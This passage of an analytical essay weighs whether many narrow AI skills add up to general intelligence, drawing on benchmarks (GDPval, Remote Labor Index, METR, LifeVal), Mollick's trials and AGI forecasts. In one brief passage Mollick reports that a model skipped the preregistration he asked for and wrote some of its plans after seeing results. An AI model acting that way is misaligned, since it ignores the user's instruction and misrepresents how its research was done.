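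Millidge also compares the present effort to expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied rules written down by specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the parts for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. It grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to keep revising them as the products changed. Today, companies pay doctors and scientists for worked examples instead of rules. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he now expects AGI slightly later than he did before. The comparison describes the labour involved better than it describes the resulting systems, since a rule applies only when its conditions are met, whereas models can often handle cases that differ somewhat from their examples.

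Patel's dilemma leaves out the cases in between. Doctors learn on the job, but they go to medical school first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's June essay, notes that training people is very expensive and that some employees don't pay for themselves for years. A model that can learn one firm's habits might still be more useful if it already knew Excel. A company that buys Excel environments may have customers who want spreadsheets now, whatever it expects its models to learn in five years.

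### One laboratory or five hundred

Another reply to Patel is that it is efficient to train a skill once and give it to every user. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to train a model to recognise macrophages, and the skill saves a laboratory two hours a week at $60 an hour. The laboratory saves $120 a week, or $6,240 a year.

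| Laboratories using the skill | Saving per year | Time to recover $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $6,240 | 8 years |
| 10 | $62,400 | Under 10 months |
| 500 | $3.1 million | 6 days |

The training is clearly worth its cost for 500 laboratories, but probably not for one, which is likely to change its methods within the eight years it would need to break even. If that laboratory changed its stain every six months, the skill would have to cost no more than $3,120 to break even. A colleague could teach a new technician in four hours, which would cost $480 at $60 an hour for each of them and pay for itself in four weeks.

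Whether 500 laboratories can share the skill depends on how well it works despite differences between their slides. For the *WILDS* benchmark (2021), Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested this with a similar task, spotting tumours in tissue. A model trained on slides from some hospitals was about 93% accurate on new slides from the same hospitals, but only about 70% accurate on slides from a hospital it had not seen. Guessing would score 50%. This supports Patel's view that small local differences matter. In later work, researchers varied the stain colours during training, and accuracy at the unseen hospital rose to around 90%. They could prepare for this difference because they knew colour was likely to vary, but one that nobody had anticipated would still cause errors.

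### Could varied practice teach a system to cope?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, hopes for a much broader version of that effect. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he suggests that training in enough varied environments might give models a general ability to act, much as training on internet text gave them common sense. Such an agent could work things out as it went in an unfamiliar situation and keep notes for itself. The training that Patel considers pointless would then produce the learner he wants.

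To test this, one could train similar models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments and measure how much help each needs with a kind of task none of them has practised. If the help needed kept falling as the number of environments rose, training on more skills would be producing something like human flexibility. The experiments on combining skills give some reason for hope, but they were too small to show whether the effect keeps growing.

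Kokotajlo also suggests that thousands of AI copies could work together like a company, so that no single model would have to learn quickly. They would talk to customers, notice which missing skill was causing trouble, build practice environments for it, train on them and update every copy. The collective might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but still learn sooner, because so many copies would be gathering it.

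For common tasks, the collective can practise quickly by running many copies at once. A skill that takes a person 40 hours of practice would take the collective 40,000 hours, which 10,000 copies can complete in four hours, plus the time needed to build the environment and train. Practising in parallel would cut the delay in adding skills and much of the labour that Millidge worries about.

It works less well for the biologist. Her laboratory may produce only 50 slides a week, and 10,000 copies looking at the same 50 slides don't have 10,000 times as much experience. Kokotajlo gives war as an example of a skill the collective couldn't learn this way, since it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same limit applies to ordinary things like one manager's temper or one customer's habit of paying late. Copies could practise on simulated managers, but the simulation would have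 to include that particular manager's quirks. The collective therefore works well when many people need the same skill or when a simulator is accurate, but poorly when the relevant experience is scarce.

Kokotajlo also expects AIs that do research to speed up the discovery of better ways to learn. Patel finds this implausible for systems that lack a child's ability to learn.

### Are fixed skills general intelligence?

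Yarrow Bouchard takes a harder line than Patel in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, so a large set of slowly learned skills doesn't qualify. We assume that a person who can play a game could adapt if an opponent tried something new, but when we say that an AI system can play it, we often mean only that it does well against the opponents it has prepared for.

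This seems right as a description of human flexibility, and KataGo's repeated losses to the same trick are a good example of the difference. Bouchard is also right that data can be hard to get. For privacy reasons, almost no recordings of psychotherapy exist outside the consulting room, so a system that needs thousands of times as many examples as a student will struggle to learn psychotherapy by imitation.

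#### How much did AlphaStar practise?

Bouchard's main evidence is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. Bouchard says AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach Grandmaster, the top league. He deliberately overestimates a human professional's practice at 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or 23 years in total. On those figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar.

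The figure of 60,000 years is hard to confirm. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, estimated for Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of roughly 200 human years. According to bit-tech, DeepMind gave a figure of up to 200 years per agent for an earlier version. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) suggests a number in between. It describes training 12 agents for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once for each. At the game's normal speed, that makes about 1,900 years per agent, or 23,000 for all twelve. The total would reach 60,000 if the matches ran at about 2.6 times normal speed.

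The human figure is just as uncertain. If a professional needs 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous play, the ratios change again:

| AlphaStar's practice | Compared with 23 years | Compared with 10,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 years (Vinyals' estimate) | 9 times | 175 times |
| 1,900 years (one agent at normal speed) | 80 times | 1,700 times |
| 60,000 years (Bouchard) | 2,600 times | 53,000 times |

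AlphaStar needed far more practice than a person by every count, so Bouchard's general point holds, but the 2,500 figure is not reliable enough for further calculations. The comparison also leaves out what people know before they start, such as what an army is and why it needs supplies.

AlphaStar also had help, since it began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. At about ten minutes each, those games add up to about 18 years of play, which is less than Bouchard allows for a professional. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and it needed the huge amount of self-play only to get from there to the top 0.2%. If a job needs only competent work and plenty of people have recorded themselves doing it, the gap in learning speed may matter much less than one would guess from AlphaStar's total.

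Bouchard also repeats a conjecture by some top players that AlphaStar stopped improving in the rankings because the same few Grandmasters kept meeting it and learned how to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues did not test this. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and they say that their results don't directly measure how well it would hold up against repeated play. Their paper does include a small example of a fixed skill meeting a changed world, though. The game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, and the team avoided retraining by having AlphaStar play only on the four familiar maps that remained. (Human players may also limit themselves to four, but they can learn the others.)

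#### Which claims have aged badly?

Language models had already produced new and correct ideas in mathematics when Bouchard wrote that they had never done so in any scientific or academic field. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic checker, found larger solutions to a known problem in combinatorics than mathematicians had. In May 2025 its successor AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known general method. Both systems relied on checking very large numbers of suggestions, so the search arguably deserves much of the credit.

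In a comment under the essay, Bouchard dismissed almost all benchmarks as evidence of progress towards AGI, except perhaps the ARC-AGI tests. Leading models have since scored almost perfectly on those tests. Developers' preparation may explain part of that, but the models also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without any change to their weights during play. A system with frozen weights can therefore adapt more within a session than Bouchard's phrase "frozen skills" suggests.

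Bouchard's argument from electricity has also lost some force. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that expanding reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the world's annual electricity supply and a million data centres. Models have improved a great deal without anyone building anything like that. Millidge's comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 suggests that better data and methods can replace some of the computing.

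The claim that AI can't learn from video as it does from text is harder to judge. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object, in laboratories absent from its training data. This shows that AI can learn from video, though still much less than language models learn from text.

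### Learning after release

*Continual learning* means gaining lasting skills from experience after people have started using a system. It would deal with the biologist's slides without anyone having to build anything for them. Patel expected AI companies to release something under that name in 2026, but thought learning as well as a person does might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and later models have gradually done better.

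For now there are partial substitutes, which store what a system has learned in notes, in its context or in its weights.

#### Notes

A system can write lessons in a file and read them at the start of the next session. This might fix the problem Patel describes with his transcripts, since Mowshowitz suggests giving the model a set of earlier corrections to read. But notes can omit important information. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because a summary had left out the reason for it.

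In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a system which kept adding to an organised list of lessons did about 10% better on tasks that required it to act. But a model that rewrote all its notes at every step once shrank them from 18,282 tokens (short pieces of text) to 122. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

#### Long contexts

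A model with a large context window can read a whole manual each time it does a task. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested this with Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, and one of the researchers learned from the same material. The researcher translated better than any of the models. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its context, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the researcher.

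That is an impressive case of picking up an unlisted skill from instructions. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) then found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. This suggests that the biologist should give a model plenty of labelled pictures as well as a description of what to look for. The model would have to reread all of this material in every session, which costs money, and it would not get better at the task unless someone kept adding examples.

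#### Changes to the weights

Changing a model's weights comes closest to how a person practises, but new training can damage old skills (catastrophic forgetting). In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model study short passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. Training on the passages themselves barely helped, and the model got 33.5% right. After reinforcement learning taught it to write useful study notes, training on those notes raised the score to 47%. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

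Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that people learn on the job in much the same way, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these differences are of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks that a little extra training would fix the podcast tasks Patel complained about, and that companies just haven't made that easy.

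Frequent updates already work in at least one product. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on whether users accepted its suggestions. Each round took about two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But Cursor's model handled over 400 million requests a day, while the invented office gets twenty a week. For the office to benefit in the same way, a model would have to learn from a few corrections, as the new employee does.

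## How much paid work can broad but uneven skill do?

A model that never learns which customers pay late can still draft letters to them, and a firm may be willing to pay for that. Two tests from autumn 2025 were designed to measure how much paid work AI models could do. In one, which used separate tasks, experts judged the best model's work to be as good as a professional's, or better, nearly half the time. In the other, which used whole freelance projects, the best system completed one in forty.

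### Separate tasks

The first test is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product (GDP). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. In each sector, OpenAI considered only occupations with at least 60% digital tasks and chose about five whose workers earn the most in total. Up to 40% of the tasks in a chosen occupation could therefore lie outside the test.

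People with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. For 220 of these, the researchers graded the models as follows:

1. The model receives a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and produces a finished piece of work.
2. Another expert in the same occupation sees the model's work next to a professional's, without labels, and says which is better or declares a tie. This takes over an hour on average.
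3. The model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties.

(The lack of labels may not have hidden much, since Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.)

Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored about 39%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors, so the scores are out of date.

When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so its work would have been catastrophic on roughly one task in 55.

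Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out how much time a firm would save. Suppose a professional lets the model try first, checks the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time

where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. The professional needs 404 minutes on average and the check takes 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person. But with w at 39%, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the firm gets its work done only 1.12 times as fast. With the much weaker GPT-4o it would have lost time.

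On the same figures, a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking it. The gain could be larger if people trusted the model enough to check less. The calculation understates the model's usefulness by leaving out the time firms already spend checking human work, but it also omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would count against the model.

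### Whole assignments

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI ran the second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the marketplace Upwork. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis, and their average price was $633.

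An AI system gets the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as meeting the brief equally well. Manus, an AI agent, came first at launch with 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

Manus did even worse when measured by dollar value. The projects it completed had earned the freelancers $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper projects.

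Many of the failures were crude. About 18% of the AI systems' submissions included corrupt or unusable files, and about 36% were incomplete. One video ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. The systems succeeded mainly at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

### Why did the scores differ so much?

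| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model does | One task from an occupation | A whole freelance project |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Agreement between human graders | 71% | 94% |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Project length explains part of the difference between the scores. Suppose a project had five independent parts, each about as hard as a GDPval task, and the client would reject it if any part was bad. A system that succeeded at each part 47.6% of the time would complete 0.476^5, or 2.4%, of such projects. That is almost exactly the Remote Labor Index's best score, though the match is partly luck, since the two tests used different kinds of work and their top scores came from different systems. Still, the calculation shows that the scores are compatible, because a system can do about half the parts of a job well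 and still almost never complete the whole job.

The kind of work also matters. Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier tests focused on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good, while much freelance work is visual. Systems often failed because they couldn't check what they had made, for instance by walking through a game or viewing a building from several angles.

A similar problem appeared in GDPval on a smaller scale. GPT-5 did not routinely check how its files looked, and over half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. This spoiled work in many different occupations. The researchers added a paragraph of instructions telling it to turn each page into an image and inspect it before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the instructions, together with some other changes to the set-up, raised its score by about five percentage points.

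Neither test covers the parts of a job that involve other people. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or talking to anyone, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves collaborating with a team or talking with a client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on both to rise as models become more useful. But they think the tasks are so well defined that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

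One of OpenAI's own experiments supports them. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. Real requests often leave out such details too. A manager who says "sort out the Henderson invoice" hasn't stated most of what an assistant needs to know.

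### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same ones. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people five hours.

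Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. In other words, the odds of success were one to one at 289 minutes and four to one at 27 minutes, so making a task about 11 times shorter multiplied the odds by four. If the curve kept that shape, making it 11 times shorter again would raise the odds to sixteen to one. A firm that wanted 94% reliability would then have to limit the model to tasks of about two and a half minutes. (This goes beyond what METR measured, and at that level a few faulty tasks in the test could distort the result.)

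Horizons have grown quickly. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test with few tasks that long can show that a model's horizon exceeds 16 hours, but not by how much.

METR's human times mostly come from people who are new to the project. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer five hours might take an experienced colleague an hour or less. The new employee described in the first section becomes that experienced colleague after six months, so a long horizon is better evidence that AI could replace temporary staff than that it could replace her.

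### Everyday tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI announced LifeVal, a test of everyday tasks such as finding childcare, dealing with government services and managing a budget. Its researchers surveyed about 4,000 people on what they wanted from a personal assistant. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, about 100 users then wrote tasks and grading criteria, and described the personal details they would give the model. They had to show they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone proposing a financial-planning task, for example, needed several years' experience working with an adviser.

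GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which was only nine months older. That is a large gain on a kind of task that few earlier tests covered. OpenAI had spent a year using LifeVal to improve its models as well as to measure them, according to its announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026). The result is therefore good evidence that developers can add everyday skills once they have identified them, but weaker evidence about how models would handle errands that nobody thought to include.

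The model scored higher on the published examples than it did overall. ETV Bharat lists five scores, including 93.1% for choosing a kindergarten after a move and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. The five average 95.6%, so the model must have scored much lower on other tasks to get 80% overall. Outsiders can't tell which tasks, because OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks, the scoring code or the margins of error, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*.

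If graders give partial credit, as scores like 93.1% for a single errand suggest, a model could also score 80% without finishing any errand. Whether that matters depends on which points it misses. A meal plan is still useful without a shopping list, but it could be dangerous if it overlooks the parent's insulin.

### Jaggedness

Researchers call such a profile *jagged*, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called the best models of April 2025 "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman at enough things to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took an expert to know where to trust them.

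Mollick returned to the phrase in November 2026 after trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and he calls the new model "almost" that. He adds that his definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

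Some of Mollick's trials went very well. He asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights, a knob and a joystick into a games console. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and wrote six games that worked first time. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this.

Others went well until they needed judgement. Mollick asked Fable for a fun website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, with fifteen weeks of lessons and tests. When he complained, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick mentioned it, but hadn't noticed any itself. He found no major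 factual errors in the final site and thinks people would have needed months to build it.

Mollick also asked Fable for an original research paper. Fable chose a question about company registration fees, found the data and estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But he had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before looking at the results, and Fable never did. It wrote some of its plans after the first results. The paper also grew to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

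In a third trial, Fable had to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. It designed a newsletter for equipment sales staff about parks and water projects planned by towns, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick stopped there, partly because he worried that customers wouldn't get good value for their money. He thinks the business might work with a few hours of human help a week.

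These are one enthusiast's impressions of projects he chose himself, and nobody has fully checked the research paper. Still, they show how the unevenness has changed since the Remote Labor Index appeared. A corrupt file is easy to spot, but a client who had never read Auden might have accepted the confident nonsense about rhythm. As the obvious errors disappear, finding the rest takes more expertise, so the time experts spend checking may not fall as fast as the error rate.

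### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day decide that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said, "AGI has arrived."

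The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. Some of these are far from anything OpenAI measured. To pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines must be able to do the jobs people do for a living. The writer Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

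Astra had strong results in several areas, including near-perfect scores on unfamiliar puzzle games in one of two set-ups. OpenAI also reported 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer. But nobody had run Astra on many of the proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

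Days after the release, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A different, more capable model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The society rightly says that the proof can't count as Astra's achievement. For someone who thinks narrow skills are enough, though, it hardly matters whether one system or three did the work, as long as a customer can get all three and something sends each problem to the right one.

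Part of the disagreement is about words. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people now often use "AGI" to mean superhuman ability, which is different from breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, another early researcher, has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster.

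Goertzel meant this as a limitation, but an employer could well see it as an advantage, because most wages pay for work that somebody else could also have done. How much work a system can take over therefore depends little on whether it counts as AGI, and more on how the tasks in a job fit together.

### Weak links

Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 95% of a worker's time, at no cost, and the other 5% take her as long as before. If she now spends all her time on that 5%, she can produce at most 1/0.05, or 20 times, as much. The same sum gives the limit for other shares:

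| Share of working time automated | Greatest possible output per worker |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The limit stays at 20 no matter how well or how fast the AI does its 95%.

A worker can reach the limit only if she can separate her 5% from the rest, and often she can't. Suppose an accountant spends 40 hours on a firm's annual accounts. AI takes over 38 hours of the work, leaving her the two hours she spends judging which debts the firm will never recover. She used to make those judgements easily because she had been through every invoice herself. If she now needs ten hours to read up on what the AI did, the accounts take her 12 hours and her output rises to 3.3 times what it was. An airline pilot's output may not rise at all, because the pilot has to be on the plane for all of a ten-hour flight even though the autopilot flies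 for most of it.

Mollick (2025) also argues in *The Shape of AI* that a very capable model can't automate a whole workflow if it fails at one critical step. Some obstacles are unrelated to skill. For example, even if a model designs drugs quickly, those drugs still have to go through clinical trials and regulatory approval.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build this idea into a model of the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call tasks *weak links* when doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another, as extra bricks can't make up for missing mortar. In their model, output depends more and more on the tasks people still do, even when fast-improving machines have taken over most tasks.

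In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply similar reasoning to a single job. The title refers to the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb assume that a product's quality equals the qualities of its tasks multiplied together. If a consultant writes a report in five parts, each with a quality of 0.9, the whole report has a quality of 0.9^5, or 0.59. Suppose a machine writes four of the parts equally well. The consultant can then spend all her time on the fifth, and if she raises it to 0.99, the report improves to 0.65. If the machine's parts were only 0.8, the report would drop to 0.41, even with her part at 0.99.

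So we can't judge whether a task is worth automating by looking at that task alone, since each decision changes how much time the worker has for the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that studies that only add up the share of tasks AI can do will overstate job losses. The worker may even earn more, because the part that only she can do then limits the value of everything else.

### Changing the work to fit the tool

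Firms can change the job, which is held fixed in these arguments. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The big improvements came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Patwardhan and colleagues cite this history as a reason a new technology can take so long to spread.

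The invented office could do something similar. Disputed invoices make up 4% of its requests, and its assistant can't settle them. If most disputes arise because customers order by email and remember the price differently, the firm could move orders to a web form where customers see and confirm the price. That might prevent three-quarters of the disputes, which would raise coverage from 93% to about 96% without any change to the assistant. The firm could also refund every dispute under £20 without looking into it, which would cost some money but require no labour.

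This reply is strong for tasks that exist only because of how a firm is organised. It works less well when someone outside the firm controls the step that needs changing. A small exporter can't redesign the customs form, and a hospital can't make its patients describe their symptoms in a standard format. Redesign can also create new rare tasks, such as dealing with a customer whose order the web form won't accept.

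When a firm removes a weak link, output can rise suddenly. Automating the first 50% of the work doubles output per worker, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%. Each further doubling requires halving the remaining work. If task frequency falls as 1/rank^1.3, a firm would need about ten times as many skills for each doubling, so it might redesign the last few per cent of a job instead of waiting for a model that can do them.

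### What the evidence supports

The weak form of the claim, that a collection of skills is enough for most tasks, now has good support for work on a computer. Models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks in 2025 and have improved a great deal since. The evidence is thinner for work that depends on a firm's unwritten habits, because the tests don't cover that kind of work.

The middle form of the claim is that such a collection can do whole jobs, and the evidence for it is mixed. In 2025 AI systems failed at nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Mollick's trials suggest that a model can now complete some assignments of that size with less than an hour of an expert's attention. But most jobs also require someone to work out which assignments need doing, talk to the people who want them and take responsibility for the result. Mollick ended his one trial of that kind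 of work before the first sale.

These tests offer little support for the strong form, that such a system would be no different from a person in practice, because they all use tasks that somebody had already written down. Mazeika and colleagues offer an argument that would cover new tasks as well. They note that electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next, because calculators lacked the people's general abilities. They think an AI that could automate all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably have much the same general abilities as people and could take on new jobs as they appeared.

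That may be true, but the condition about overfitting assumes most of what needs proving. Assistants X and Y did equally well on the office's old tasks, but only Y could handle the customs declaration. To tell such systems apart, the researchers could buy a new batch of freelance projects every year and separately score the kinds of work that didn't exist when the developers trained their models. If the models did about as well on new kinds of work as on old ones, that would be the first real support for the strong form.

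## What does the answer change in forecasts of AI?

In late 2026, forecasters' dates for AGI, or something close to it, ranged from 2027 to 2050. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they are also forecasting different things. A collection of narrow skills would meet only some of their definitions.

### Which milestone is each date for?

On Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, about 1,800 forecasters have estimated when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. One system has to pass four tests:

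1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won silver in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
2. It gets at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask, for example, what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the case because it is too big".
3. It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
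4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The wording quoted in Matuschak's notes requires a single system and excludes one "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems". Four narrow models that each passed one test would therefore not count, however useful they were.

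That rule already matters because the three tests Ethan Mollick counted as passed in February 2026 were passed by three different models (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Of the four tests, only the Atari game remained on his count. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Turing test the hardest of the four because only it has an opponent, a judge who can look for weaknesses.

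The median date moved from April 2027 in August 2025 to June 2028 in June 2026, a delay of 14 months, even though models improved a great deal during those ten months. By late October 2026 it was back to September 2027. Forecasters also gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of those forecasts may just be old. But some forecasters may think that a suitable system already exists and nobody has put it through all four tests, in which case the date partly reflects when they expect someone to run them.

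Metaculus also has a harder question, about the first "general AI", with a median forecast of November 2030. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, and assemble a complicated model car. A rigid model that lacks human flexibility and can't create new abilities for itself might still qualify, a concern described in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* on the betting site Manifold. Bettors put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but there were too few of them for the figure to mean much.

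The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). FRI defines AGI by the share of tasks it covers. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the definition as AI that outdoes the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

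The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI companies will reach certain milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an AI company has an *automated coder* once it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two later milestones. A company with a *superhuman AI researcher* would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

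| Milestone | Could separate skills count? | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | No | November 2030 |
| AGI (FRI) | Probably | 2050 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures) | Yes | 2027 or earlier, implied by the next row |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures) | Yes | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures) | Probably | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

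In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028. The newer forecast implies an earlier date, because a company probably wouldn't dismiss all its researchers while it still needed human programmers.

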